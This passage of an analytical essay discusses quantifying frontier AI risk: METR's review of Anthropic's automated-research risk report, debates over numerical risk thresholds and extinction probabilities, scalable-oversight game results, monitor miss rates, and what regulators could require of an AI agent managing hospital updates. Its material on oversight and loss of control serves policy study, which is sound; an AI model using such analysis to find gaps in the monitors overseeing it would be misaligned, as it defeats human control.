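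Outside reviewers can test such a rating only as far as the developer lets them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, then updated its review because it expected the company to change the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report, so the reviewers could check the argument but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

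One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical, but it measures the speed of progress, not the chance of harm. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's developers reach the threshold when they see or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

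With uncertainty this wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, yet the public sentence put the company clearly on one side of the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

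METR also made its own estimate for October, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic said in an early November securities filing, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra judged from METR's report that the company had probably already crossed it.

The dispute was possible because METR could compare a numerical claim, "not yet by a factor of 2", with Anthropic's data. Most readers can't repeat the comparison. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

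### The case for numerical thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare two kinds of limit. A capability threshold defines what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, while a risk threshold defines how much harm is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

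"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about harm and not about abilities as such. A risk threshold also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently. But the paper argues that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to apply such thresholds directly. It therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It adds that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

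This leaves much to judgement. Suppose a regulator will accept one additional major cyberattack per century because of a model, and 500 groups attempt such an attack each year. The model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01/500, or 1 in 50,000. Testers would need about 150,000 realistic trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. They will instead use a cruder indicator, such as whether the model can complete a simulated attack on its own, and someone has to judge how that indicator relates to the original limit.

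The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who recalled putting the chance that the first atomic test would set off a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark argues that feeling good about their systems isn't enough, and that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

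Compton's number is a doubtful model for AI governance. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946), the technical report on the question, contains no such probability. It argues that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, but it ends by recommending further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, a reservation that Compton's number leaves out.

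*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), by Tegmark and his students, offers a way to start the calculation. The researchers had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should win about ten games for each one it loses. They estimated that, with a gap of that size, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 9.4% of the time in a war game. These are useful measurements of the games, but turning them into a chance of losing control of a real system requires assuming that real oversight resembles one of the games. The choice of game alone can change the estimated success rate more than fivefold.

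Other researchers start with smaller questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps, so that critics can challenge a single step, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and experts simulated by language models estimate these quantities from scores on two standard tests of hacking ability, and a computer simulation combines the estimates thousands of times to produce a range. But the estimates still depend on a judgement about how test scores relate to success against a real company, and repeating the simulation does not correct a mistaken judgement.

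### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, argue that a government needs a reason to rely on a probability before it restricts people's freedom. They consider three possible sources:

1. Past cases can supply a rate, as they do for car insurance, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
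2. A well-tested theory can supply a probability, as physics does for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI.
3. Forecasters can supply their own judgement, but nobody can check whether they are good at judging rare or unprecedented events.

Some critics conclude that forecasts of AI extinction are feelings expressed as numbers. In one large forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

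A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 is too high by a factor of 100, but scores worse on average than one who gives the true chance by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. Over a few hundred questions, that gap would be too small to detect among the ordinary differences between forecasters.

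One reply is that governments must either act or not, and either choice implies some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments can choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) repeats their objection to the probabilities and recommends resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Their approach works for cheap measures with other benefits, but it gives less guidance on a costly measure that makes sense only if the risk is high, such as stopping the training of a powerful model.

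A better reply is to separate the probability of extinction from the probabilities of smaller events. Developers can measure how often a monitor misses a planted attack, because they can plant thousands. Lewis and colleagues drew a similar line in 1978, accepting subjective probabilities for individual steps in a reactor accident if the analysts labelled them clearly and the experts knew that kind of event well. They compared such experts to racegoers, whose betting odds closely match the results over many races. They urged extra caution where nobody had any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. By that standard, analysts can use a monitor's miss rate as an input but not a probability of human extinction.

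Barrett and colleagues' work on AI safety cases falls between the two positions. They found credible confidence figures hard to produce, but thought rough ones could help in deciding which defeaters to investigate first. They also proposed ways to explain the remaining doubt to the executives who decide whether to release a model. A figure that is wrong by a factor of three may still place the most important doubt near the top of the list, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a release threshold.

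### What a regulator could require

The developer of the agent that cannot install unsigned software might want to let it manage updates for a group of hospitals, and claim a 1 in a million chance per year of a dangerous failure. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the agent checks signatures. If the agent installs 1,000 signed updates a year, and 1 in 100,000 of them contains a dangerous fault that its supplier missed, the yearly risk is about 1%, or 10,000 times the developer's figure.

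Requiring a number would expose a developer who had made no estimate and let the regulator compare the claim with later incidents. The requirement would not reveal the assumption that signed updates are safe. If approval depended on the number, the developer would also have a reason to adjust the inputs.

**Requiring a range and the assumptions behind it** would be better. The developer might write that the risk is 1 in a million if every signed update is safe, and up to 1% if suppliers sign dangerous updates at a stated rate. The regulator could then ask for the suppliers' records. But if the developer has never considered that a signed update could be dangerous, the range will be too narrow. A developer can also make the range so wide that no later event could contradict it.

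**Capping claims**, as British nuclear inspectors do for computer systems, protects against errors that nobody has identified. Suppose the regulator won't credit any single AI safeguard with a risk below 1 in 1,000 per year, and the hospitals need 1 in 100,000. The developer must add an independent safeguard, such as trying each update in one hospital ward first. But the agent can still be riskier than the cap assumes, and in this example its true risk is ten times higher. Nuclear regulators also chose their limit after decades of experience with fairly simple software, and there is no comparable experience with AI agents. A cap that is too strict would give a developer no credit for better evidence.

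**Requiring answers to defeaters** would be the most direct way to find this mistake. A reviewer who asks "What if a supplier signs a dangerous update?" needs no probability to see that the proof doesn't cover that case. However, the result depends on who asks the questions, and a developer that writes its own list may leave this one out. The method also can't show whether the remaining doubt is small enough.

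The table compares the four requirements by the kind of false assurance they would prevent.

| Requirement | Dropped condition | Adjusted inputs | Precision taken for accuracy | One property taken for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Misses it | May encourage it | May encourage it | Misses it |
| A range with assumptions | Catches it if the assumption is on the list | Makes it easier to spot | Catches it if the limits are honest | Catches it only if the developer states what the proof leaves out |
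| A cap on claims | Limits the harm | Removes the reward below the cap | Removes the reward below the cap | Limits the harm |
| Answers to defeaters | Catches it if a reviewer asks | Catches it if a reviewer checks the inputs | Mostly misses it | Catches it if a reviewer asks |

A combination covers more of the table, but the order matters. For the hospital agent, a regulator could follow Bloomfield and Rushby and leave the numbers until last. Outside reviewers would first look for defeaters, with access to the evidence as well as the developer's report. The developer would then give a range for the remaining risk and state its assumptions, and the regulator would apply the cap to the developer's claim. The NRC's 1979 rules suggest a further condition, that nobody may quote the result without its uncertainty, even in the summary.

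This would cost more than any single requirement, and the reviewers might share the developer's blind spots. The regulator should also decide, before seeing the estimated range, whether to judge by its upper or lower end. If the range for the hospital agent runs from 1 in a million to 1% and the limit is 1 in 100,000, a regulator using the upper end would block the agent, while one using the lower end would approve it. A regulator who chooses after seeing the range can pick whichever end gives the answer somebody already wants.
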